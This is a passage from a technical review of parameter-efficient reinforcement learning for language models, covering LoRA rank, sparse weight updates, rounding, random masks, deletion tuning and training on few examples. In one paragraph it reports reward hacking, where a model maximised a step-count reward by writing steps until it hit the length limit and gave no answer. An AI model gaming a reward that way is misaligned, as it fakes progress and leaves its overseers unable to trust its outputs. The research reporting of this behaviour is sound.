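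Rank made no detectable difference. With the final-answer reward, rank 1 scored 55.0% and full fine-tuning 55.3%. With the token-by-token reward, they scored 42.7% and 42.0%. But the test had only 100 problems, so differences of about five points would be indistinguishable from noise. The runs were also too short to strain the adapter's capacity much. They sampled 1,600 answers of at most 1,536 tokens, or at most 2.5 million bits at one bit per token. Tan and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter on a model of similar size stores about 2.3 million bits. The experiment therefore shows that a denser reward does not need a higher rank in a short run, but it did not test longer runs.

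Zhu and colleagues tested much smaller adapters on mathematics. They trained the same TinyLoRA adapter with either right-or-wrong rewards or a teacher's token-by-token signal. After the same number of steps, the teacher's signal had produced about 10% more training reward. Richer information should not have helped if the adapter's capacity had been the bottleneck, so the difficulty with these adapters seems to be at least partly in finding good parameter values.

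The most visible effect in the Stanford project was reward hacking. The step-by-step reward raised accuracy to nearly 50% and then drove it to zero. Because this reward grew with the number of plausible-looking steps, the model learned to write more and more of them until it reached the length limit without giving an answer. This happened at every rank from 1 to 256 and under full fine-tuning, so restricting the update to a single direction per matrix did not prevent it.

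## Which weights have to change?

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change, but Mukherjee and colleagues reported in May 2025 that most weights look exactly the same after reinforcement learning as before. Later experiments found that rounding hides many of the changes, and that training a random selection of weights can work about as well as training the ones that change in full fine-tuning. These results point away from the idea, suggested by the original finding, that a model learns from rewards through a special set of weights that an engineer could identify in advance and train with everything else frozen.

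### Retraining only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of weights unchanged across ten public models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86.0% of its weights unchanged even after thousands of training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread fairly evenly across layers and matrices, except that the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale the signals passing through the model, hardly changed.

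To find out whether the unchanged weights played any part in training, the team trained a model twice. The first run was ordinary full fine-tuning. Comparing its result with the starting model gave a mask m, with a 1 for every weight that had changed and a 0 for every weight that had not. The second run began from the same starting model, with the same data, settings and number of steps, but multiplied the gradient by the mask before each update:

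masked gradient = m ⊙ ∇L(θ).

Here θ denotes the weights, L is the training loss, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A weight with a 0 in the mask received no gradient, so it stayed frozen.

They did this with DPO and with PRIME, an on-policy method that rewards intermediate reasoning steps as well as final answers. The DPO models averaged 41.9% on five reasoning tests after masked training and 40.3% after full fine-tuning. These tests do not measure how well the models satisfied human preferences. With PRIME, masked training scored 72.2% on MATH-500 and full fine-tuning scored 69.8%. That gap is 12 problems out of 500, so the result is better evidence that the two methods match than that masking helps.

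The two runs also ended with similar weights. After DPO, 94.0% of the weights agreed to within 0.00001, and after PRIME 90.5% did; all agreed to within 0.0001. But the frozen weights agree automatically, because the mask selected them for not having changed. If the DPO run left about as many weights unchanged as the public model trained in the same way (81.4%), then roughly a third of the trained weights differed by more than 0.00001. Agreement to within 0.0001 is also a weak test, because Adam, the usual optimiser, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. At the learning rate in these runs, 0.0000005, a weight needs about 200 steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001.

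The experiment shows that the masked weights were enough to reach the same accuracy. It did not test whether a different set of the same size would have done as well. The mask was also available only after full fine-tuning had finished.

Some evidence suggested that the set of weights that changed was special. When two DPO runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, against 37% expected by chance. Even when a DPO run and a PRIME run used different data, 59% of the weights that changed under DPO also changed under PRIME, against 23% expected by chance.

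The KL penalty had little effect on the sparsity. GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The source of the training answers seemed to matter much more. Training a Qwen model on its own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, even though the method was supervised fine-tuning. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues reason that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability. Many of these comparisons use public models, which can also differ in learning rate and length of training, and the learning rate turned out to matter.

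### How rounding hides small changes

Most of these models store each weight in bf16, which has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Seven bits give 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps between neighbouring values are wider for larger numbers.

Between 1/64 (about 0.0156) and 1/32 (about 0.0313), adjacent bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate of about 0.000001, so one step might move a weight in this range from 0.02 to 0.020001. This rounds to the same bf16 value as before, so the stored weight doesn't change. A change has to exceed half the gap to register, which here takes about 60 steps in the same direction.

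Small updates show up sooner in smaller weights. Near 0.0001, the gap between adjacent representable values is about 0.0000005, so a single step of 0.000001 is visible. Just above 1, the gap is 0.0078, and it would take nearly 4,000 steps of that size in the same direction for a change to show. Layer-normalisation weights are often close to 1, which may be why so few of them appeared to change.

Some training programs keep a 32-bit copy of each weight and round it to 16 bits only to run or save the model. Steps too small to change the 16-bit weight add up in the copy until the rounded weight moves to the next value. A program that keeps only the 16-bit weight can lose every such step permanently. *PocketRL* (Du, 2026) prevents this by using an extra half byte per weight to carry the rounding error forward.

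In *The Path Not Taken* (November 2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues challenged the original interpretation on these grounds. (This group, at Meta and the University of Texas at Austin, is not the Zhu group that derived accuracy guarantees for TinyLoRA.) When they raised the learning rate so that more steps were large enough to register, the sparsity largely disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that most of the sparsity vanished when the weights were stored in 32 bits, although task performance did not improve. The hidden changes are therefore real, but recording them does not seem to help.

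This undermines Mukherjee and colleagues' conclusion, from comparing 21 checkpoints of a PRIME run, that training never updated 72% of the weights and that another 8% moved and then returned to their starting values. Checkpoints store rounded weights, so a weight that received no gradient looks the same as one that moved by less than half the gap between adjacent representable values.

A separate problem is that, under their fixed tolerance of 0.00001, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged, even though about 134 bf16 gaps separate the two values. In their appendix, lowering the tolerance to 0.00000001 reduces the share of unchanged weights from 96.0% to 71.8% for the model at the top of their range, and from 80.8% to 52.5% for a Mistral model trained with PPO. For the model at the bottom of the range, the share falls only from 68.5% to 68.1%.

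Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one of 0.1%, which treats two bf16 weights as equal only if their stored bits are identical. By this measure, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT between 0.6% and 18.8%. Most of their models were newer, so the recount reflects different models as well as a different tolerance. The lowest reinforcement learning figures came from a model with 1.5 billion weights after a very long run on varied tasks, and the highest from a model with 30 billion. In one comparison that started from the same 14-billion-weight Qwen model, SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged and GRPO left 68.3%.

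### Why changes land where they do

Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. The software they used, verl, keeps its gradient sums and the optimiser's running averages in 32 bits, so they argue that the training itself must favour some weights over others. They call this preference a bias of the pretrained model.

Their first evidence is that separate runs change similar weights. They compared five models that other groups had trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, using different data and algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that changed in both models by the number that changed in at least one. In the layer they examined most closely, this ratio (the Jaccard overlap) averaged between 0.55 and 0.60 for each type of matrix, against 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along particular rows or columns.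 In a run they tracked over time, the stripes appeared early and stayed in place as more weights changed.

To explain the pattern, they propose three stages, which they call gates. The first is the limit that on-policy sampling and clipping place on how far each step can move the policy. For a small change Δ in the weights, the resulting KL divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the policy is to changes in the weights. If F is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, a KL limit of 0.005 lets a step move the weights by up to 0.01 along the first and 0.1 along the second. The limit applies to each step separately, so the total divergence can still grow, and it rose steadily in a run without a KL penalty.

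The second gate concerns where a limited step goes. Pretraining gives each weight matrix a few strong directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that the policy is especially sensitive to changes in these, so reinforcement learning should mostly change other directions. They prove only a bound on how much a small update can change the strong directions and their strengths. If a matrix's two strongest directions have strengths 10 and 4, an update whose largest strength is 0.06 can change either strength by at most 0.06 and rotate the strongest direction by at most about half a degree. The bound holds for any update of that size, whether it comes from a reward or from imitation, so it explains why small updates preserve a matrix's main structure but not why reinforcement learning would avoid particular weights.

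Rounding, the third gate, hides the weakest changes, so a tendency to change some weights more than others looks like a sharp division between changed and unchanged weights.

The best support for the second gate comes from measuring the strengths and directions of the weight matrices, rather than counting changed weights. Both stayed almost the same in models trained with reinforcement learning, while SFT altered them much more. This was also true of the two 14-billion-weight models, which had similar mathematics scores. Models trained to use tools showed the same stability, as did two trained on human preferences with DPO and a related method, SimPO.

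The evidence about individual weights is harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues identified "principal weights" by reconstructing each matrix from only its strongest directions and selecting the largest entries. Reinforcement learning changed fewer of these than expected by chance, and more of the weights closest to zero. But a small update is more likely to survive rounding when the weight itself is small. Runs from the same starting model begin with the same small weights, so rounding could also explain some of the overlap between runs.

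One experiment was meant to show that the model's structure causes the overlap. The team rotated two attention matrices so that the rotations cancelled and the model's answers stayed the same. Overlap with the original run then fell to chance level in the altered layers and remained high elsewhere. This rules out the data and the algorithm as the source of the pattern, but it does not distinguish the second gate from the third, because a rotation also changes which individual entries are small.

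### Can the theory pick the right weights?

If reinforcement learning naturally avoids principal weights, it might work best when it trains only the others. Zhu and colleagues tested this on the 1.5-billion-weight model. They computed their masks before training, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues needed a completed run first. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four sets of mathematics problems.

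| Weights allowed to change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal only | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small only | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

The order is roughly what the theory predicts, and after 500 steps the best mask nearly matched full fine-tuning. But choosing the weights by the theory instead of at random added only 0.9 points after 320 steps and 1.5 after 500. The masked runs also appear to have used the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, 0.000001. That puts principal weights at a disadvantage, because they tend to be large and small updates are less likely to change them.

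The team also tested PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from a matrix's strongest directions. PiSSA brought no clear gain over ordinary LoRA, and training often collapsed at higher learning rates. The team concluded that reinforcement learning needs its own methods for choosing what to train, because methods designed for SFT tend to target the wrong directions.

TinyLoRA is a counterexample to a strict version of this advice, since it made large gains by changing each matrix only within its two strongest directions. PiSSA's failures may therefore come more from the size of its steps than from their location.

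### Twenty random masks

A more direct test is to pick the weights without any theory, as *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, February 2026) does. The name refers to Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large network contains a small "winning" subnetwork that can match the whole network when trained alone. Finding one normally requires repeated rounds of training and pruning.

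Adewuyi and colleagues trained a fixed number of randomly chosen weights in every matrix and froze the rest. They used GRPO without a KL penalty on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The tasks were solving mathematics problems and sorting a growing list of names alphabetically.

Training worked with all 20 random masks tested, each of which left 1% of the weights trainable, and nearly all matched or beat full fine-tuning. Any two masks shared almost no weights (a Jaccard overlap of about 0.005), so the successful runs could not have depended on a shared set of important weights. Accuracy stayed close to that of full fine-tuning down to about 0.05% of the weights. It fell sharply at 0.01%, and training collapsed below that. Even above 0.01%, masked runs collapsed more often than full fine-tuning did.

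The masks needed much higher learning rates. Full fine-tuning used 0.000001, while training 1% of the weights used 0.0001 and training 0.1% used 0.001. This is expected if each weight has about the same influence on the reward, because a hundredth as many weights must each move a hundred times as far to have the same total effect. At 0.0001, a single step is also large enough to change the stored value of a weight of 0.02. Zhu and colleagues' random mask may have fallen short of full fine-tuning partly because its learning rate was not raised in this way.

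Different sets of weights can produce the same change. Suppose increasing the reward requires two adjustments to the policy, each of size 3. Moving weight a by one unit adds 1 to the first adjustment and 2 to the second. Weight b adds 2 and 1, and weight c adds 1 and −1. Moving a and b by one unit each produces the required change. So does moving a by 2 and c by 1, or b by 2 and c by −1. Any two of the three weights are enough, because only two adjustments are needed and each weight affects both.

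Adewuyi and colleagues use the Fisher matrix to extend this reasoning to whole models. They assume that each training step is small, that nearly all of the policy's sensitivity lies along r directions, where r is far smaller than the number of weights, and that each of these directions involves many weights. A random set of more than r weights can then probably approximate any change that the step would have made to the policy, and the approximation improves as the set grows.

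They estimated r at about 44 from the gradients of the 0.5-billion-weight model on the sorting task. The collapse near 0.01% occurred with about 49,000 trainable weights, over a thousand times as many, so the theory is consistent with the threshold but does not predict it. One possible reason for the gap is that the important directions shift during training, while the mask stays fixed. The threshold is also not a general minimum for learning from a reward. TinyLoRA worked with 13 parameters, but each of them changes many weights together, whereas a random mask has to combine separate, unrelated weights.

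The estimate of 44 directions and Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that updates have nearly full rank can both be right. Adewuyi and colleagues measured gradients, while Mukherjee and colleagues measured the total change over a run. Rank also counts every direction in which there is any change, however slight. An update with one direction of strength 10 and thousands of strength 0.001 has full rank, although almost all of the change lies along one direction. Rounding can also raise the rank, because it adds a slightly different error to each entry.

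Random masks also work in supervised fine-tuning. Adewuyi and colleagues cite earlier work by Xu and Zhang in which training a random 0.001% of the weights was enough for supervised fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks. In image recognition, however, random masks had failed, and researchers had to search for good subnetworks. The difference may be due to how much a large language model has already learned before fine-tuning begins.

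### Training one layer

Some choices of weights work worse than others. When Adewuyi and colleagues took the 1% of weights they trained entirely from the first layer or entirely from the last, the models did worse than when the weights were chosen at random from every layer.

The middle of the model is more promising. Hong (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, trained one layer at a time and froze the others. The study defines a layer's contribution as the share of the full improvement that training it alone achieves:

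layer contribution = (score after training the layer − starting score) / (score after full training − starting score).

If a model starts at 40%, reaches 60% with full training and reaches 55% when only one layer is trained, that layer's contribution is 0.75. A contribution above 1 means that training only that layer worked better than training the whole model.

The study covered seven Qwen models, three reinforcement learning algorithms (GRPO, Dr. GRPO and GiGPO), and tasks in mathematics, programming and multi-step decision-making. In many cases, training a single layer achieved most of the gain from training all of them, and in some cases it achieved more. The best layers were usually in the middle, while those near the input and output contributed much less. The ranking of the layers was similar across tasks, algorithms and models. An engineer could therefore rank the layers once on a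 task that needs little compute and reuse the result, at least within the Qwen family.

Hong's results show that training a single well-placed layer can often match the score of full fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of 28 layers holds about 3% of the weights. When all layers can change, training spreads its changes evenly over them. Mukherjee and colleagues had inferred from this that reproducing full fine-tuning would require updating every layer, but reproducing its score, at least, often does not.

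### Learning by deleting weights

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) tested a more restrictive kind of update. Its method, Deletion Tuning, uses training only to choose which weights to set to zero, and leaves all the others at their original values.

It deletes weights from one matrix in each layer's MLP, called the gate projection. In these models, the MLP calculates

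down(SiLU(gate(x)) ⊙ up(x)),

where x is the input, SiLU is a fixed function, and down, gate and up are multiplications by three weight matrices. The gate's output determines how strongly each intermediate value reaches the final multiplication, so a small change in the gate can strengthen or weaken signals that the model already calculates.

A choice between keeping and deleting has no gradient, so Lu and colleagues replace it with a gradual one during training. Each gate weight in W gets a trainable number in a matrix G of the same shape, and the model uses

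W ⊙ σ(αG).

The sigmoid function σ turns each entry of G into a factor between 0 and 1, and α controls how sharply the factor switches between the two. In the GRPO runs, α rises from 1,000 to 10,000. An entry of 0.001 gives a factor of 0.73 at the start and 0.99995 at the end, while an entry of −0.001 gives 0.27 and then 0.00005. After training, the factors become exactly 1 where G is positive and 0 where it is negative. This step changed accuracy by at most 0.08 points.

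The method produces a very sparse update but has to train many parameters to find it. Llama 3 8B has nearly 1.9 billion gate weights, each with its own entry in G. After training, fewer than 0.05% of the model's weights differ from the original, and deploying the update requires only a record of which ones to delete.

Before training begins, the initial values of G delete about 0.18% of the gate weights. Some of these are the weights with the lowest scores on Wanda, a pruning method that scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input, and the rest are random. In Llama 3 8B, the share of all weights deleted hardly changed between the first saved checkpoint (0.0456%) and the last (0.0459%).

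The table compares the method with full fine-tuning, rank-1 LoRA and a random mask of 0.05% of the weights, all trained with GRPO. The figures for the Llama models are percentages on GSM8K, and those for the Qwen models are average percentages across six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | All weights | Rank-1 LoRA | Random 0.05% | Deletions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 | 60.5 | 59.3 | 58.6 | 54.4 |
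| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.5 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 82.2 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.3 | 83.2 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 10.4 | 19.0 | 20.3 | 20.2 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 37.7 | 44.4 | 43.6 | 43.9 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.2 | 51.9 | 52.1 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 44.4 | 54.9 | – | – | 55.4 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 49.4 | 58.4 | – | – | 58.5 |

Deletions matched full fine-tuning in every model with seven billion weights or more and fell short in the smaller ones. In Qwen2.5 3B, they produced 64% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Their leads in the larger models are too small to mean much. For Qwen2.5 7B, deletions finished 0.4 points ahead, but one problem on the 30-problem AIME test changes the six-benchmark average by 0.6 points. The model with deletions solved three more AIME problems than the fully fine-tuned model and three fewer on AMC, another competition test.

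Most of the improvement came from learning which weights to delete. Lu and colleagues also pruned each model with Wanda alone, trying eight levels of pruning and keeping the best result. This added at most 2.4 points, whereas the trained masks added up to 53.2. The largest gain needs some caution. The instruction-tuned model behind it originally scored only 1.2% on school mathematics, probably in part because of how it formatted its answers.

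Models could also adapt through a small set of weights when trained without a reward. In supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 3B scored 22.3% with deletions and 21.2% with full fine-tuning on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. It scored 11.4% with either method on BBEH, a harder reasoning suite. Qwen2.5 7B learned to use tools from a version of itself that was given reference answers, and reached 69.1% with deletions and 68.0% with full fine-tuning.

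### Why so many choices can work

These results are compatible because the weights that training changes by default aren't necessarily the ones it needs to change. When all weights are trainable, the optimiser makes many small changes across the model, and rounding determines which of them are visible. If most weights are frozen, the rest can compensate by changing more. Suppose full fine-tuning would leave 80% of a model's weights unchanged. It would then leave about 80% of the weights in a random mask unchanged too, but training only the weights in that mask can still work.

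Lu and colleagues' measurements support this distinction. On Llama 3 8B, rank-1 LoRA changed the strengths of the weight matrices up to 84 times as much as full fine-tuning did, yet the two scored 83.4% and 83.2%. The random masks changed principal weights about as often as chance would predict, while full fine-tuning changed them less often, and again the scores were nearly the same. Reinforcement learning may avoid the strongest directions when nothing restricts it, but it can score well without avoiding them.

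Deletion Tuning came closest to full fine-tuning on these measures taken together. Lu and colleagues suggest that this resemblance helps explain its accuracy, but LoRA's scores make that doubtful. Deletion Tuning's initial deletions may also contribute to the resemblance, because about a quarter of them are weights with low Wanda scores. These weights are often small and so less likely to be principal weights.

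Random masks still fail when they contain too few weights, training only the first or last layers works poorly, and LoRA does worse when it adapts only the attention matrices. Outside these cases, a random mask is a sensible baseline for any method meant to find important weights, as long as each method has its own learning rate. Zhu and colleagues included a random mask but seem to have kept the learning rate fixed, and Mukherjee and colleagues' retraining experiment had no random mask.

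The redundancy also makes it harder to infer a model's new abilities from the weights that changed. Lu and colleagues propose comparing the deletions for different tasks to locate what each task altered. But if many masks work for the same task, each mask shows only one of the sets of weights that could have been deleted. A first step would be to check whether independent runs on the same task delete the same weights.

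Models with similar scores on the trained task can still behave differently on other tasks. In Lu and colleagues' Llama runs, deletions kept accuracy on six other benchmarks within one point of the starting model's, while the other methods lost up to 5.4 points.

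## How little training data is enough?

Finding the 13-parameter update still took 7,500 problems. Other researchers have trained every weight but used less data: about a thousand examples for imitation, or a single problem for training with a reward. Both approaches can work well when the model already has most of the ability being trained. But the counts are misleading, because training on one problem can involve sampling more than a million answers, and finding a thousand good examples can mean searching through millions of candidates.

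### Imitating a thousand examples

The best-known result on small datasets concerns human preferences. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's 65-billion-weight LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with answers, using supervised fine-tuning alone. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The set contained about 750,000 tokens.

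Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA to a LLaMA model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not raise the ratings, but filtering the answers in the training examples for quality did.

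Zhou and colleagues explain this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it which formats to use when responding to people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to mathematical reasoning by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on detailed solutions to 817 problems. The model's accuracy rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on the 2024 AIME and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH-500. Its average across ten tests rose from 49.9% to 72.8%. Training the same model on 114,000 examples with solutions from DeepSeek-R1 raised the average to 58.3%, and training it on 100,000 examples from the NuminaMath collection lowered it to 32.3%.

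These runs differed in more than the number of examples. Ye and colleagues collected solutions from human experts and strong reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and kept the ones that explained and checked their steps most carefully. When they trained on the same 500 problems and varied only the quality of the solutions, the model trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME than the one trained on the worst. The starting model had also already undergone extensive post-training, so the 817 examples added to much larger earlier datasets.

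The starting model mattered a lot. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size with less mathematics and code in its pretraining, reached only 10.0% on AIME after the same training. Some of that gap probably existed before this training, but the result fits the view that a few examples can only bring out abilities a model already nearly has.

### Style and skill

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that LIMA's evidence came from chat-style prompts, where the judges reward good presentation. They trained one copy of the base model Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K math problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test, and the GSM8K-trained model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same test questions, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the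 time and the GSM8K-trained model's less than 1% of the time.

They also varied the number of examples up to 10,000. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. Accuracy roughly followed a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15. Such a curve has to flatten eventually, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but on mathematics it had not done so by the end of the 7,500-problem training set.

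Part of the dispute is over what "superficial" means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring superficiality by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, where the program can use the model's weights without counting them toward its length. The program may contain training examples, an adapter or a prompt, so all three can be compared in bits. The hypothesis then becomes that many tasks need a long program without the model but a short one with it.

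Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any working program sets an upper limit on its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some tasks in mathematics, translation and instruction following. For comparison, LIMA's examples would compress to roughly 90 to 190 kilobytes at one to two bits per token. Getting the best scores from models that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training shortened the programs by several orders of magnitude. These results are consistent with both sides, since pretraining makes a high score possible and post-training makes it much easier to reach. LIMO started from a model that had already had much of this post-training, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues started from base models.

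A small supervised set may also be most useful as preparation for training with a reward. In experiments with a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that minimal examples were enough to teach the form of an answer, and that reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

### One problem, a million answers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, cut the data for reward training to a single mathematics problem. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model with extra mathematics in its pretraining. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and had the model write eight answers to each copy, so every step produced 1,024 graded answers. A run of 2,000 steps samples about two million answers. The method reduces the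 number of problems with known answers needed for training, but Wang and colleagues say it saves no computation and may need more than ordinary training.

One of the two best problems asks for the wind speed that would put a certain pressure on a sail. It is fairly easy for the model, which usually gets every step right before the last one, calculating the cube root of 2,048. The recorded answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong, since the cube root is about 12.7. Before training, 57.8% of the model's answers were 12.7 and only 6.3% were 12.8.

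The table shows the results for this problem alongside several control runs. Figures are percentages, and the average covers six mathematics benchmarks.

| Treatment of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Reward for correct answers, 1,209 problems | 73.6 | 35.9 |
| Reward for correct answers, sail problem only | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| Reward for correct answers, cube root only | 65.4 | 30.0 |
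| Reward for readable format, 1,209 problems | 65.0 | 28.7 |
| Reward for readable format, sail problem only | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Entropy bonus only, 20 steps | 63.4 | 25.0 |
| No training, solved sail problem in the prompt | 59.0 | 25.5 |

Training on one problem did nearly as well as training on 1,209. Training on a geometry problem did slightly better, with 73.6% on MATH-500 and 35.7% on average. Wang and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 20 steps and reported the one with the best average on the test benchmarks. This inflates the scores of all the trained models, so it affects the comparison with the untrained model more than the comparison between one problem and 1,209.

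The control runs show that much of the gain had little to do with learning to solve problems. The format reward gives a point whenever the checking program can find a final answer, even a wrong one. Training on the sail problem with this reward produced 80% of the gain on MATH-500 and 67% of the gain on the six-benchmark average. The untrained model often failed to mark its final answer in the expected way, and on MATH-500 it repeated itself at the end of about 40% of its answers. Rewarding correct answers added another 7.4 points on MATH-500 and 5.8 on average. These added points are a better estimate of the correctness reward's contribution than the full gain.

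The entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens, whether or not its answers are correct. It helped for a few steps before the output became random. Showing the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B the solved sail problem in its prompt raised its average from 22.4% to 37.4% without changing the weights. Training on the problem raised it to 40.2%. The model evidently had the ability before training, but Qwen's pretraining data may overlap with the benchmarks, which would make these models an unusually favourable case.

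Other models gained less. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct went from 17.5% to 19.0%, but the full set only took it to 19.8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general-purpose base model without the extra mathematics training, reached 15.0% with one problem, well short of the 22.0% it reached with all 1,209, but 16 problems took it to 21.0%.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved scores in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem written to combine several subjects worked better than any single natural problem.

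In Wang and colleagues' runs, the model's accuracy on the sail problem approached 100% within 100 steps, yet its benchmark average rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. This later gain is surprising because GRPO seemingly had nothing left to learn from once the model solved the sail problem almost every time. Late in training, the model's reasoning on the sail problem became multilingual gibberish that still contained a correct calculation, while its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

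### Prompts that teach nothing

Because GRPO learns nothing from the reward when all the answers in a group score the same, a prompt is useful only if it produces mixed groups, with both right and wrong answers. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G independent answers is mixed is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With eight answers and a success rate of 50%, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 1 − 2/256, or 99%. At a success rate of 5%, the chance is 34%, because all eight answers are wrong about two times in three.

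| Success rate | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 56% |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |

A model can keep learning from one problem after almost mastering it, because its rare mistakes still have a strong effect on training. At 99% accuracy, about ten of the 128 groups of eight answers in each step still contain a mistake. In a group with one wrong answer, that answer has an advantage of about −2.6 and each of the seven right ones about +0.4. Wang and colleagues think the entropy bonus keeps producing these mistakes by pushing the model to vary its answers, while the reward penalises variations that break the solution. Without the bonus, test scores improved little after about step 150.

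The calculation also explains their experiments with wrong labels. When they changed the recorded answer to a number the model would never guess, the advantages were always zero and only the entropy bonus had an effect. The best MATH-500 score was 64.4%, about the same as with the bonus alone. When they changed the recorded answer to 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gave, training rewarded that mistake and the best score was 57.0%, compared with 74.8% with the original label.

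A weak model can have trouble starting to learn. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained small models with LoRA and groups of eight for up to 24 hours on one graphics processor. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct scored 10.6% on a set of AMC competition problems both before and after training. They attribute this to a "cold start", in which random sampling rarely finds a first correct answer, and suggest a short stage of supervised training first.

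The same arithmetic applies to agents, which carry out a task over many actions and often get a reward only at the end. At a success rate of 5%, it takes an average of three groups of eight, or 24 attempts, to get one mixed group. At 1%, it takes about 13 groups, or 104 attempts. If each attempt involves 50 actions, the model takes about 5,200 actions before it learns anything from the reward. Choosing tasks of suitable difficulty therefore saves more in agent training than in mathematics, where an attempt is a single answer.

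### Choosing problems with LearnAlign

The simplest way to select data for GRPO is to keep problems that the model solves some of the time. LIMO's selection would suit GRPO badly, because Ye and colleagues kept problems that even strong models usually failed. A model can learn from such a problem by imitation, since the solution is provided, but it can't learn the solution from a reward if it never finds it.

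Difficulty alone doesn't indicate whether learning one problem will help with others. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LearnAlign*, combine it with a measure based on gradients. Suppose training takes a small step of size η on problem i. The loss on problem j then changes by approximately

−η · (gᵢ · gⱼ),

where gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients for the two problems. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on one problem also helps with the other.

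The method has four steps.

1. Train the model briefly on a random sample, 300 problems for GSM8K or 1,000 for a larger collection, so that its gradients better reflect those it will have during training.
2. Sample several answers to every problem, calculate the success rate p, and give the problem a learnability of p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.11 at one in eight, and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails.
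3. Calculate each problem's GRPO gradient, compress it with a random projection and scale it to length 1.
4. For every pair of problems, multiply the two learnabilities by the similarity of the two gradients. Average each problem's scores over the whole collection and keep the problems with the highest averages.

The scaling in the third step corrects a bias towards problems with short solutions, which arises because gradients tend to be larger for shorter answers. The scaling uses learnability, instead of the gradient's original magnitude, to measure how much the model can learn from a problem.

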